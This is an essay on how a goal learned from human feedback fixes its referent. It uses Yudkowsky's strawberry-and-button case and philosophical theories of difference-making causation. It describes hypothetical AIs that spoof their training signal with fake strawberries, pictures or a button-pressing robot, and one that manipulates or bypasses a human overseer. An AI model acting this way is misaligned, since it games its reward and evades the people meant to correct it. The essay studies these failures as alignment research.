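# Difference-making causation and what a learned goal refers to

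## Why a goal learned from observations can refer to the wrong thing

An AI system can learn a goal from people without anyone writing it down. People show the system examples, rate its outputs or press a button when it does well, and a training algorithm turns this feedback into something the system tries to bring about. The system receives only a record of human observations, such as images, judgements and button presses, but the people usually mean the condition in the world that causes those observations. A goal's *referent* is the thing or condition in the world that the goal is about. If the referent of a learned goal is the button press, the system can fully achieve its goal without giving its trainers anything they wanted.

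One way to work out what a learned goal refers to is to use a theory of causation. On a *difference-making* account, a cause is, roughly, something that would have changed the effect if it had been different. Perhaps a learned goal could refer to whatever made the difference to the observations. Whether this works depends on details, most of which come up in a small example.

### The strawberry on the pedestal

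In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI tasked with putting a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, User1 chooses objects and puts them in front of the webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Each press labels a positive example of the goal. After training, the AI can fetch or make objects itself, and User2 may keep giving feedback.

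The case is deliberately limited to the difficulty of getting the right concept across to the AI. Its parent entry in the same wiki, *identify goal concept*, sets aside larger worries, such as an AI that mugs someone for a strawberry, and assumes that people have a good enough idea of what a strawberry is. In that entry, a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and a goal concept picks out the states that the AI steers towards.

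Behind each label Yudkowsky draws a long causal chain: a farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, User2 sees it, classifies it and presses the button. Four links are enough for most purposes:

strawberry (S) → strawberry-like image (I) → judgement (J) → button press (B)

S is 1 when a real strawberry is on the pedestal and 0 otherwise. I is 1 when the viewers receive an image that looks like a strawberry, J is 1 when User2 judges that there is a strawberry, and B is 1 when the button goes down. In the original case, User2 looks at the pedestal directly while the AI has only the webcam, so there are two images. The short chain simplifies this by giving both viewers the same image, as if User2 were watching the webcam's feed.

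After training, the AI might make a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool User2. It might hold a picture of a strawberry in front of the camera, an example from Yudkowsky's companion entry, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016). Or it might build a small robot that runs over and presses the button. All three get the button pressed without putting a real strawberry on the pedestal.

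| What happens | S | I | J | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strawberry on the pedestal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plastic strawberry on the pedestal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture held before the camera | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot presses the button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The plastic strawberry and the picture have identical rows, but they go wrong in different ways. The plastic strawberry is in the right place but is the wrong kind of object. In the picture case, the pedestal may be empty. Distinguishing the two cases requires another variable, such as the shape of whatever is on the pedestal.

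### The chain as a causal graph

The strawberry chain is a very simple *causal graph*, a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to effects. The arrow from I to J means, roughly, that the image makes some difference to the judgement by a route that passes through no other variable in the diagram. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the diagram includes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). If we add a variable for the signal in User2's optic nerve, the image is no longer a direct cause of the judgement. Causes near the observation are *proximal* and causes further back are *distal*. Relative to the button press, J is the most proximal cause in the chain and S the most distal.

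An *intervention*, usually written do(V=v), sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. Holding up a picture amounts to do(I=1), which cuts the arrow from S to I. The arrows from I to J and from J to B still work, so User2 judges that there is a strawberry and presses. The robot performs do(B=1), which cuts only the last arrow. Yudkowsky also mentions an AI that rewrites User2's brain, which would be do(J=1).

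Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Suppose User1 puts out a real strawberry on half the trials. On an ordinary trial, observing a strawberry-like image raises the probability of a real strawberry from one half to nearly one. If someone instead produces the image by putting a picture in front of the lens, which is the intervention do(I=1), the probability stays at one half, because the picture doesn't affect what is on the pedestal and carries no information about it.

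One more term does a good deal of work later. One variable *screens off* a second from a third when, given the value of the first, the second carries no further information about the third. In the chain, the image screens off the strawberry from the judgement:

P(J | I, S) = P(J | I)

User2 reacts to what she sees, so she will judge two objects alike if they look exactly alike to her, whatever they are made of. Her judgement screens off the strawberry from the press, so once we know her judgement, knowing whether the object is a real strawberry doesn't help us predict whether she will press. But the strawberry does not screen off the judgement from the press, because someone who knows only that S is 0 will wrongly predict no press for a plastic strawberry.

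### Why the button fits the labels better than the strawberry

That asymmetry makes it less likely that the AI will settle on the strawberry by itself. A learner with labelled cases looks for the concept that best separates the positive cases from the negative ones, and the labels here are button presses. In Yudkowsky's example, User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while the object on show is a scarf. No fact about strawberries, strawberry farms or User2's beliefs explains that press. To predict every label, the AI must take into account that presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor.

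Suppose that in three of 1,000 training trials, User1 has unknowingly put out a convincing plastic strawberry, and that in another trial User2 slips. The concept "strawberry on the pedestal" then gets four labels wrong. "Strawberry-like image" and "User2 judges that there is a strawberry" each get one wrong, and "whatever makes the button go down" gets none wrong.

The reason is general. A downstream concept takes in the upstream causes automatically: if strawberry-shaped things lead User2 to press, they already count among the things that lead to presses. An upstream concept cannot take in accidents that happen later in the chain. (Screening off turns this into a proof, at least where accuracy on the labels is all that counts.)

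If the labels contain no mistakes, all four concepts fit them perfectly, so accuracy cannot distinguish between them. Which concept the learner acquires then depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference among concepts that fit equally well. This bias has to rule out a great many concepts. *Magical Categories*, an earlier essay on the same theme, counts the possible concepts for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positives and negatives.

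A learner that prefers simple concepts might also tolerate four errors in a thousand. But errors accumulate as the data grow, while the penalty for a more complicated concept is counted only once, so with enough data the learner should favor the more accurate concept. It also isn't obvious that the strawberry is the simpler concept. For an AI that already has a model of the control room, a button going down may be much easier to describe than a fruit.

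The problem may also appear late. An AI might understand strawberries during development but User2's psychology only afterwards. Until then, the upstream concept is the best one it has, and its behaviour looks fine in every test.

Any AI that tests hypotheses about its reward by experiment will keep finding support for "whatever makes the button go down", because every result arrives through the button. The label comes back positive if the AI presses the button itself when User2 sees no strawberry, and also if it shows User2 a plastic strawberry. Yudkowsky considers adding a User3 who watches and overrides false positives, but the AI could also model User3, and then manipulate or bypass that person.

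The AI in this story has made no factual mistake, since the label does depend on the button. But User1 and User2 were using the label to talk about something else. More data and better experiments won't fix this, because they improve the AI's knowledge of what produces labels, which was already correct.

### Remedies, and a toy version of the problem

Yudkowsky suggests a few remedies but doesn't present any of them as a solution. *Conservatism* would have the AI plan outcomes as similar as possible to those labeled positive in training. If the strawberry always came from a supermarket, the AI goes to the same supermarket for the same brand. It is hard to say how similar the outcomes need to be. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers. The AI should not produce absurdly tiny ones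 just because they are cheap, but it also should not reject every screwdriver that doesn't exactly match a training example.

With *ambiguity identification*, the AI would notice that its training leaves the goal open, and ask about it. It would have to ask in words or describe hypothetical cases in detail, because User2 would just press again if shown an actual plastic strawberry.

A more specialised remedy is to make the learner look for a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, one that does not go through User2 or the force on the button. Yudkowsky expects the forbidden concept to return in another form. The AI could learn increasingly complicated "properties of the strawberry" until they amount to a model of how User2 reacts, and a plastic strawberry that fools her would then count as a strawberry. He still thinks the problem may be manageable, for example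 by limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough.

Taylor and colleagues sketch a different approach, using the example of an AI whose goal is to have a sandwich in a room. A human first puts a real sandwich there, and the AI records what state the world seems to be in. The goal is then to reach similar states, where similarity depends on features that help to predict future observations. A photograph of a sandwich fails as soon as the camera moves. But a complete virtual reality wired into the AI's sensors would pass, because the AI's future observations would all match those it would have with a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues tentatively suggest using only features that change slowly. The state inside the virtual reality would then have to be close to the state just before the AI entered it, when looking around would still have shown that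 there was no sandwich. They add that the idea needs formal work.

What would count as solving the problem, even in miniature? The companion entry by Yudkowsky asks for an algorithm that

- (a) has a causal model of its environment,
- (b) can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of its own sense data,
- (c) can learn and pursue a goal concept,
- (d) could spoof its own senses or make fake objects, and
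- (e) pursues only the goal about the cause, even when spoofing is open to it.

The strawberry entry adds that a good test should include a stand-in for User2 who makes regular mistakes, and ways to work the button that appear only after training.

A third entry, Arbital's *Environmental goals*, states a similar test in symbols, using the example of an apricot on a plate. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when the apricot is there. During training, the designers restrict the AI's actions to a narrow range. Within that range, the variables Eₘ₊₁ to Eₙ stay at zero and the reward equals E₁. Later the range widens, those variables can take other values, and some of those values yield reward more easily than apricots do. The AI should still use its new abilities to produce apricots more effectively. Neither switching off its learning at the end of training nor tying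 the goal to a sensor that the AI can never interfere with would count as a solution.

### Feedback as evidence

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes that feedback should count as evidence about an AI's target and should not define it. It considers an AI whose goal is "Friendliness". If the AI aims at whatever its internal concept of Friendliness contains, it can succeed by rewriting the concept. If it aims at a fixed description, it has a motive to resist programmers who want to correct the description. The paper proposes that the AI should instead aim at something external, which its current description only approximates.

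The AI then treats what the programmers type as evidence. In one worked example, it starts 90% confident that something is Friendly. When it reads a statement from the programmers that the thing is unFriendly, its confidence drops to about 0.1%, because in its model programmers almost never call a Friendly thing unFriendly.

This structure seems right, but it leaves the hard part open because the calculation assumes that "Friendly" already refers to something the programmers know about. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish "this is Friendly" from "this is what programmers call Friendly", and the second hypothesis would better predict what they type, including what they type by accident. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning that the goals of a carelessly defined system will probably turn out to be "mere proxies" for whatever signals can adjust them.

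### Reference, discovery and pursuit

It helps to separate three questions that the strawberry case runs together.

People's goals concern things like trees, cars and other people, which appear as unobserved variables in their models of the world. *The Pointers Problem* argues that before an AI can learn what people value about these things, someone has to say what the variables refer to in the world. Some variables refer to nothing real, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

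Suppose an AI's goal refers to real food in a room, and its training signals come from a camera, a scale and a human with a button. Taylor and colleagues point out that these signals would be the same whether the AI supplied food or an object that fooled all three.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) give examples of deep learning systems that competently pursue an undesired goal in new situations, and argue that this can happen even when the designers' specification is correct. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a learned goal can refer to the physical implementation of the reward rather than its content. Even a perfect definition of "strawberry on the pedestal" would not by itself stop training from producing an AI that pursues button presses.

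The *difference-making rule* holds that a learned goal refers to whatever made the difference to the human observations from which the AI learned it. Settling what the goal refers to would not make the strawberry easy to find or guarantee that the AI goes after it, but until that is settled, it is unclear what finding the strawberry would mean. Arbital comes close to the rule when it describes the task as "pointing" the AI at a particular hidden cause of its sense data. Causal graphs suit the rule because causal models, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, already presuppose a broadly difference-making notion of causation. No single work appears to combine these ideas into one proposal, so the rule as stated here is a reconstruction.

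## What it means to make a difference, and the rule this gives for reference

The difference-making rule is only as clear as the phrase "made the difference". Philosophers of causation have given that phrase several exact meanings, which give the same answer in easy cases but different answers about lookalikes and accidents. One training trial is enough to compare them. User1 puts a real strawberry on the pedestal, User2 sees it and presses the button, and we ask what made the difference to the press.

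### Would the press have happened anyway?

David Lewis's answer, from 1973, starts with the thought that without a cause, its effect would not have occurred. McHugh (2024), in *An Analysis of Difference-Making*, presents Lewis's idea as a pair of conditionals. An event E *causally depends* on a separate event C when

- if C occurred, E would occur, and
- if C did not occur, E would not occur.

Lewis evaluates the "did not occur" conditional by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which C doesn't happen and checking whether E happens there. The other conditional is automatically true if C and E both happened, because on Lewis's view no other world is as much like ours as our own. Lewis counts C as a cause of E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

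The strawberry passes the test, because if User1 hadn't put it there, the pedestal would have been empty or held something like a scarf, and User2 wouldn't have pressed the button. The image and the judgement also pass, but so do the lamp above the pedestal, the wiring behind the button and User2's decision to come to work that morning. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, quotes Lewis as wanting a "broad and nondiscriminatory concept of causation". That breadth is harmless for Lewis's purposes, but it is a problem for reference, because nobody was trying to teach the AI to keep a lamp on.

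Whether the strawberry made a difference also depends on what would have replaced it. If User1's second choice was a convincing plastic strawberry, User2 would have pressed anyway, so the press did not depend on the real one.

James Woodward's interventionist theory (2003) defines causation in terms of an experiment instead of the closest possible world. X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, Montminy and Russo (2015) describe causes on this theory as handles for manipulating their effects.

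This rules out mere correlates. Suppose User1 carries the strawberries in a supermarket bag and leaves it on the table. The bag is there on nearly every trial with a press, but taking it away wouldn't affect the press, because both are effects of User1's decision to show a strawberry. Hitchcock gives a medical example in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* Coughing raises the probability of lung cancer because coughers are more likely to be smokers, but it doesn't cause lung cancer.

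An AI that only observes can't always tell whether changing one quantity would change another or whether the two are merely correlated. Suppose two quantities are correlated and a third screens off one from the other. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) points out that three causal structures remain possible: a chain through the third quantity in either direction, or the third quantity as a common cause of both. Correlations with further quantities can show which structure is correct, and so can an experiment.

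The strawberry, the image and the judgement are all causes of the press on Woodward's test, because an intervention that removes any one of them prevents the press. Choosing only the direct cause would give a single referent, but in the four-link chain the direct cause is User2's judgement.

### Present with the cause, absent without it

Neither Lewis's test nor Woodward's gets rid of the lamp. A stricter condition does. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, were asking whether a mental state can cause behaviour when the brain state underneath it already suffices for that behaviour. On their account, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G just in case

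- (i) every relevantly similar possible situation with F also has G, and
- (ii) every relevantly similar possible situation without F also lacks G.

They illustrate the conditions with a drug that cures every patient who takes at least 150 mg and nobody who takes less. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails (i), because 100 mg doesn't cure anyone. "Exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because 200 mg works as well. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions. Philosophers call this kind of fit between cause and effect *proportionality*.

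Unlike Lewis, List and Menzies let other worlds be as close to the actual world as it is to itself, so F and G can both occur without condition (i) holding. On Lewis's account, (i) would hold automatically whenever both occurred.

The lamp fails (i), because it was also on when User1 showed a scarf and User2 didn't press. Whether the strawberry passes depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If they include only trials with real strawberries, scarves and empty pedestals, then the strawberry, the image and the judgement all pass. If they also include trials with a convincing plastic strawberry, the real strawberry fails (ii), while the image and the judgement still pass. If we add the trial in which User2 slips on the banana peel, the image and the judgement fail (ii) as well.

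List and Menzies allow various ways to specify the relevant situations and don't choose among them in general. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, shows how much this choice matters. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red things. Scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson one, and Sophie pecks. The exact shade seems irrelevant, since she would have pecked at any red disc. But if the disc hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue and Sophie wouldn't have pecked, so "crimson" and "red" both meet the two conditions. The same thing can happen in training. If User1's only props are a scarf and strawberries of one supermarket brand, "strawberry of that brand" and "strawberry" both meet the conditions.

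Jäger also objects that List and Menzies let extra worlds count as closest without explaining which ones. This seems right, and the plastic strawberry example revealed the same gap.

### Rather than what?

Each verdict so far has depended on an unstated alternative: an empty pedestal, a scarf, or a blue disc. Contrastive theories of causation make the alternative part of the causal claim.

Hitchcock (1996), in *Farewell to Binary Causation*, argues that causation holds only relative to an alternative to the cause. A golfer badly slices her drive, and the ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one more likely than not swinging would have, but less likely than a clean hit would have. Hitchcock concludes that the slice caused the hole-in-one relative to the first alternative but not the second, and that neither comparison is objectively correct.

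Fred Dretske had already noticed in 1977 that a speaker's emphasis can indicate the alternative. Suppose Susan steals a bicycle and the police arrest her. Her *stealing* the bicycle caused the arrest, because she could have acquired it legally and not been arrested, but her stealing the *bicycle* did not, because she would also have been arrested for stealing something else. Dretske's example and Hitchcock's theory both contrast the cause with an alternative, in the form "c rather than c* causes e". Bas van Fraassen's work on explanation inspired the form "c causes e rather than e*", which contrasts the effect instead.

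Schaffer puts a contrast on both sides:

c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

Roughly, the claim is true if and only if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. An earlier version from 2005, quoted in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal 2015), uses sets of events as the contrasts, written C* and E*. Single contrasts are enough for most examples.

Some causal claims can't be settled without specifying what the effect is contrasted with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes a painter who can choose blue, red or green paint and chooses blue. Choosing blue rather than red caused the canvas to be blue rather than red. It did not cause the canvas to be blue rather than green, because red paint wouldn't have made the canvas green. The same entry gives another reason to include the effect's contrast, which applies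 directly to the strawberry chain. The effect at one link in a causal chain is the cause at the next, so if causes have contrasts, effects need them too. For example, when a domino topples rather than staying upright, it makes the next one topple rather than stay upright, and so on along the row.

Schaffer's train example shows that whether the same event counts as a cause can depend on the contrast. A switch has three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station and "express" sends it there fast. Someone sets the switch to local and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express did not cause them to arrive, because they would have arrived either way, but it did cause them to arrive slowly rather than fast.

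Genetics supplies a case closer to the strawberry. In guinea pigs, as Weber and De Bal explain, animals with the gene pairs BB and Bb are both black, and animals with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb causes an animal to be black. Having BB rather than Bb does not, because on the outside the two kinds of animal look the same. Real strawberries and good plastic ones also look the same, and the verdicts follow the same pattern:

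| A real strawberry on the pedestal, rather than… | Did it cause a press rather than no press? |
|---|---|
| an empty pedestal | Yes |
| a scarf | Yes |
| a convincing plastic strawberry | No |
| a real strawberry of another brand | No |

Northcott's *Causation and contrast classes* (2008) argues that we can't avoid the choice by putting all of these alternatives into one contrast class. On Northcott's definition, causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all members of the cause's contrast class stand in the right relation to the effect's contrast class, or none do. The empty pedestal and the scarf form a uniform class, but adding the plastic strawberry makes it mixed, and then there is no fact about whether the real strawberry caused the press.

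### Two places or four?

Many philosophers think these theories build too much into causation. On the standard view, causation is a two-place relation between a cause and an effect, as "the short circuit caused the fire" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies. People do sometimes use "rather than" in causal claims. A short sentence can also stand for a longer thought, as when "Ann prefers chocolate" leaves out what she prefers it to. And grammar may mislead, since "the rock is moving" seems to describe absolute motion, which physics doesn't recognise.

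Contrastivists also argue that two-place causal questions can lack a definite answer. Suppose Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Her moderate smoking made the cancer more likely than abstaining would have, but less likely than heavy smoking would have. Hitchcock thinks the question of whether it caused the cancer has no answer until someone names the alternative. A defender of the two-place view can reply that we should just ask whether Jane would have got cancer had she not smoked, and accept the answer.

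Both sides agree that what people are willing to call a cause varies with the conversation. Forest rangers blame a fire on lightning and treat oxygen as background. Visitors from Venus, where lightning is common and there is no oxygen, would blame the oxygen. The usual two-place explanation is that both are causes, and that a ranger who called the oxygen a cause would be saying something true but irrelevant. Schaffer answers that the remark sounds false, and that rangers would deny that the oxygen caused the fire and say the lightning did. People don't deny a truth just because it is irrelevant. In a story of Kierkegaard's, a madman keeps announcing that the earth is round, and no sane listener is inclined to deny it.

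Montminy and Russo defend a more developed two-place account, which keeps the alternatives but holds that speakers' interests never affect which ones are relevant. On their account, c causes e when both occur and at least one relevant alteration of c would have led to something significantly different from e. Removing c completely is always a relevant alteration. Whether other alterations are relevant depends on the circumstances and on general human norms, including statistical and moral ones.

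Montminy and Russo also argue that contrastivists change the facts of a case while claiming to change only the conversation. In one example, a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger, so the terrorist detonates a bomb with the left one. Most people would deny that the bite caused the explosion. Schaffer gets the opposite verdict by adding that the dog was supposed to bite the terrorist's head off. They say this is new information about the dog, which a two-place theory can take into account.

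Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, objects that the contrastive test ignores what would really have happened without the cause. Suppose someone says that Susan's throwing a rock rather than walking away caused the window to shatter, then adds that if she hadn't thrown the rock, she would have thrown a brick. The two statements seem to contradict each other. If they do, "rather than walking away" implies that she would otherwise have walked away, but under the contrastive test, whether she would have is irrelevant to the truth of the claim.

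Céspedes replies that a contrastive claim concerns what would have happened under the stated alternative, however unlikely that alternative was. On this view, "Susan's stealing the bicycle caused her arrest" is incomplete without a contrast. Steglich-Petersen concedes that the objection rests on an intuition Céspedes doesn't share, and that it can't settle the dispute alone. In *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, Céspedes and Baumann (2022) defend contrastivism using a view of context that they consider compatible with two-place causation too.

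For a rule about reference, the number of places in the causal relation matters less than what supplies the alternatives. If the circumstances supply them, as Montminy and Russo hold, then the strawberry counts as a cause of the press simply because User2 would not have pressed at an empty pedestal. That is convenient, but the image and the judgement count as causes in the same way. Which other alterations are relevant also depends partly on human norms, which an AI still learning what people want may not know.

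The four-place form lets the designer state the alternatives explicitly. Bebb (2021), in *Demarcating Contextualism and Contrastivism*, describes contrasts as filling argument places that ordinary causal sentences leave hidden. Once these places are filled, whether the claim is true depends on the causal facts. On Schaffer's account of legal causation, as Weber and De Bal report it, the law has a convention for filling them. The cause is contrasted with lawful conduct, and the effect with a better outcome for the plaintiff. If a boy drowns while a lifeguard naps, the court asks what would have happened if the lifeguard had been paying attention, not if the lifeguard had gone off to smoke a cigarette. A designer could adopt a similar convention for training, for instance by always contrasting a positive example with one of the objects that User1 shows as a negative example.

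### Writing the rule down

A definition of making a difference also has to exclude the trivial difference that A makes to itself. McHugh starts from the most literal reading of the phrase, on which A makes a difference if some sentence D holds if A is true but doesn't hold if A is false. Every A meets this condition, because D can be A itself. McHugh fixes this by discounting the swap between A and its negation. When we consider the case where A is false, we replace any mention of A in D with "not A". If D is just A, it becomes "not A", which holds in that case, so the spurious difference disappears.

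McHugh calls a relation a *difference-making relation* if, whenever it holds between A and B, A makes a difference to B. In the main version of the definition, A must make the same kind of difference every time. Lewis's causal dependence, raising the probability of something, and knowing something on the basis of evidence all qualify. McHugh proves that, under minimal assumptions, the same relations qualify whatever theory of conditionals one accepts.

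This generality is useful here because it shows that "whatever made the difference" can mean several things. In Lewis's relation, the difference is whether the effect occurs. In a theory by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens, which McHugh also discusses, it is whether the cause *produces* the effect, which it can do even when a backup would otherwise have produced it. A rule for reference therefore has to specify which kind of difference counts. It also has to exclude the trivial case, because otherwise every button press would be its own referent.

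Let O be the variable for the human observation, o the value it took, and o* the contrast. Let u stand for the background, meaning everything in the situation that the intervention leaves alone. The difference-making rule is then:

> The referent is a variable V, other than O, with values v and v* such that, in background u,
> do(V=v) yields O=o, and
> do(V=v*) yields O=o*.

The AI's goal is to bring about V=v. This formula is a reconstruction that applies Schaffer's four-place relation to causal graphs, replacing c and c* with v and v*, and e and e* with o and o*. The translation is natural because Schaffer already observes that the range of values a model gives a variable works as a space of contrasts.

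If v is the value V actually had, the first line holds automatically, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The rule then reduces to the second line, which is Schaffer's test. If we require both lines to hold across a range of backgrounds, the first line no longer holds automatically, and the rule comes close to List and Menzies's condition. If User2 is not perfectly reliable, "yields" is too strong. A probabilistic version would require only that do(V=v) make o more probable than do(V=v*) does.

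In the ordinary trial, the strawberry is on the pedestal, so S is 1, and nothing interferes further down the chain. The mechanisms are as simple as possible, with I taking the value of S, J the value of I, and B the value of J. The observation is a press (B=1) and the contrast is no press (B=0).

| Intervention | S | I | J | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(S=1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(S=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
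| do(I=1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(I=0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(J=1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(J=0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The strawberry, the image and the judgement all satisfy the rule, because setting the variable for any of them to 1 yields a press and setting it to 0 yields none. When someone blocks the image or changes User2's mind, the press disappears even though the real strawberry is still on the pedestal.

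### What the rule leaves open

The formula therefore doesn't determine which link in the chain the goal is about. It allows S, I, J and any other link someone adds to the model, from the farm to the finger on the button. A designer could add a preference for the earliest or latest cause, but would need to justify it separately.

The formula also doesn't determine how broadly to describe the link. Let R be 1 when there is something red on the pedestal. If the alternative to the strawberry was a grey scarf, R satisfies the formula just as S does, and so does a variable for strawberries of one brand. It is also unclear what do(R=1) means, since either a tomato or a strawberry would set R to 1. Contrasting a real strawberry with a plastic one, the obvious way to narrow the description, doesn't work because both get the button pressed, so that pair of values can never satisfy the second line.

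The last open choice is the background u, which is the counterfactual situation in which the interventions take place. To see its effect, add two variables to the model. L is 1 when there is a convincing lookalike on the pedestal, so that I is 1 if either S or L is. X is 1 when something other than User2's judgement pushes the button, so that B is 1 if either J or X is. In each of these situations the button goes down:

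| Situation | Variables that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|
| Real strawberry, no interference (S=1, L=0, X=0) | S, I, J |
| Plastic strawberry (S=0, L=1, X=0) | L, I, J |
| Scarf on show, and User2 slips (S=0, L=0, X=1) | X |

If we apply the rule to the slip alone, the referent is an accident in the control room. A designer has to say which trials count, how to combine them, and whether u stays as it was in training or becomes whatever situation the AI is in later. If the AI has built a robot that holds the button down, no strawberry makes a difference to the press, and recomputing the referent in that situation would give the robot's push.

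## Which link in the causal chain the rule selects

In an ordinary trial, the strawberry, the image and User2's judgement all satisfy the difference-making rule, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. One obvious candidate is that the goal refers to whatever made the *biggest* difference to the button press. The three differences will almost never be equal in a noisy chain, so this version usually selects a single link, but it has the problem that this link is User2's judgement.

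### Differences shrink along a chain

Suppose the links in the strawberry chain have these strengths:

| Link | Chance of the effect with the cause | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry → image | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Image → judgement | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Judgement → press | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The 0.10 in the first row comes from plastic strawberries and pictures. The 0.95 is below 1 because User1's sleeve sometimes hides the fruit. The 0.01 in the last row covers slips on banana peels.

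Suppose too that the chain is *unconfounded*, meaning that no outside factor influences more than one of its variables. Setting a variable to a value then gives the same probabilities as observing that value, so ordinary conditional probabilities measure how much difference each variable makes.

To find the difference that S makes to J, we split the cases by whether a strawberry-like image occurs. Because I screens off S from J,

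P(J | S) = P(I | S) P(J | I) + [1 − P(I | S)] P(J | not I)

which rearranges to

P(J | S) = P(J | not I) + P(I | S) [P(J | I) − P(J | not I)]

The same equation holds with "not S" in place of S. Subtracting the second version from the first removes the opening term and leaves

P(J | S) − P(J | not S) = [P(I | S) − P(I | not S)] × [P(J | I) − P(J | not I)]

So the difference S makes to J is the product of the differences at the two links. Repeating the step for the press adds a third factor, and the strawberry's difference is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.80.

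| Cause | Chance of a press with it | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Image | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Judgement | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

No link can make a difference larger than 1, so each extra link shrinks the product or leaves it unchanged. An upstream cause can make as large a difference as a downstream one if every link between them is perfect, but never a larger one. Comparing ratios instead ranks the causes in the same order. A press is about 7.5 times as likely with a strawberry as without one, 33 times as likely with a strawberry-like image, and 99 times as likely with the judgement.

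Even if User1 never used a lookalike and nothing ever hid the fruit, so that the first link was perfect, the strawberry would only match the image at 0.94, still below the judgement. The judgement isn't a stable stopping point either. If we add a variable between J and B for User2's finger going down, the finger makes at least as big a difference as the judgement.

### The distality problem

Philosophers of mind have worked on a version of this problem for decades. On a *causal theory of mental content*, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. But a dog causes the thought by way of light, the retina and the optic nerve, and each of these also causes the thought. The *distality problem* is to explain why the thought is about the dog and not about some earlier or later link. Considering only normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, doesn't help because,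 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, dogs still produce the thought through retinal images in those conditions.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, discuss cells in the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Suppose that their activity depends more strongly on faces than on anything else outside the head. It will normally depend just as strongly on activity at an earlier stage of vision. A theory that uses the strongest statistical dependence to determine what cells represent then implies that these cells represent another part of the brain.

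Fred Dretske's theory avoids the shrinking by requiring every link to be perfect. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. One reason is that a perfect copy of a perfect copy should carry the same information as the original. A threshold of 0.9 would not guarantee this, because two links of 0.91 can leave the whole chain below 0.9.

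When every link is perfect, however, no one cause can be singled out. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button outside, then the sound carries both pieces of information. Similarly, all three causes in the noiseless strawberry chain make a difference of exactly 1.

### Eight theories and their hybrids

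Could any theory built from probabilities alone solve the distality problem? Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine theories on which the content of a mental state depends only on the probabilities that connect it with its possible causes. They also test each theory on the *disjunction problem*. A distant fox may trigger a "dog" thought too, so a theory must explain why the thought is about dogs and not about "dogs or distant foxes". (Plastic strawberries raise the same question about User2's presses.)

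Roche and Sober deliberately make both tests easy. In the distality test, a distal cause leads to the intended content, which leads to a proximal cause, which leads to the mental state. Each cause raises the probability of everything after it and screens off everything before it. A theory passes if it picks the middle cause as the content on even one assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic. In the disjunction test, the mental state sometimes accompanies X and sometimes accompanies Y, and X and Y never occur together. To pass, a theory must pick X as the content, rather than Y or "X or Y", on at least one assignment. Roche and Sober call the task of passing both tests the *hard problem*.

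In the table, B is the mental state, or in our case the button press, and C is a candidate for its content.

| Theory | C is the content if and only if… | Disjunction | Distality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | the probability of C given B is 1 | No | No | No |
| T2 | the probability of B given C is 1 | Yes | No | No |
| T3/T4 | B and C raise each other's probability | Yes | No | No |
| T5 | C is the most probable candidate given B | No | Yes | No |
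| T6 | B is more probable given C than given any other candidate | Yes | No | No |
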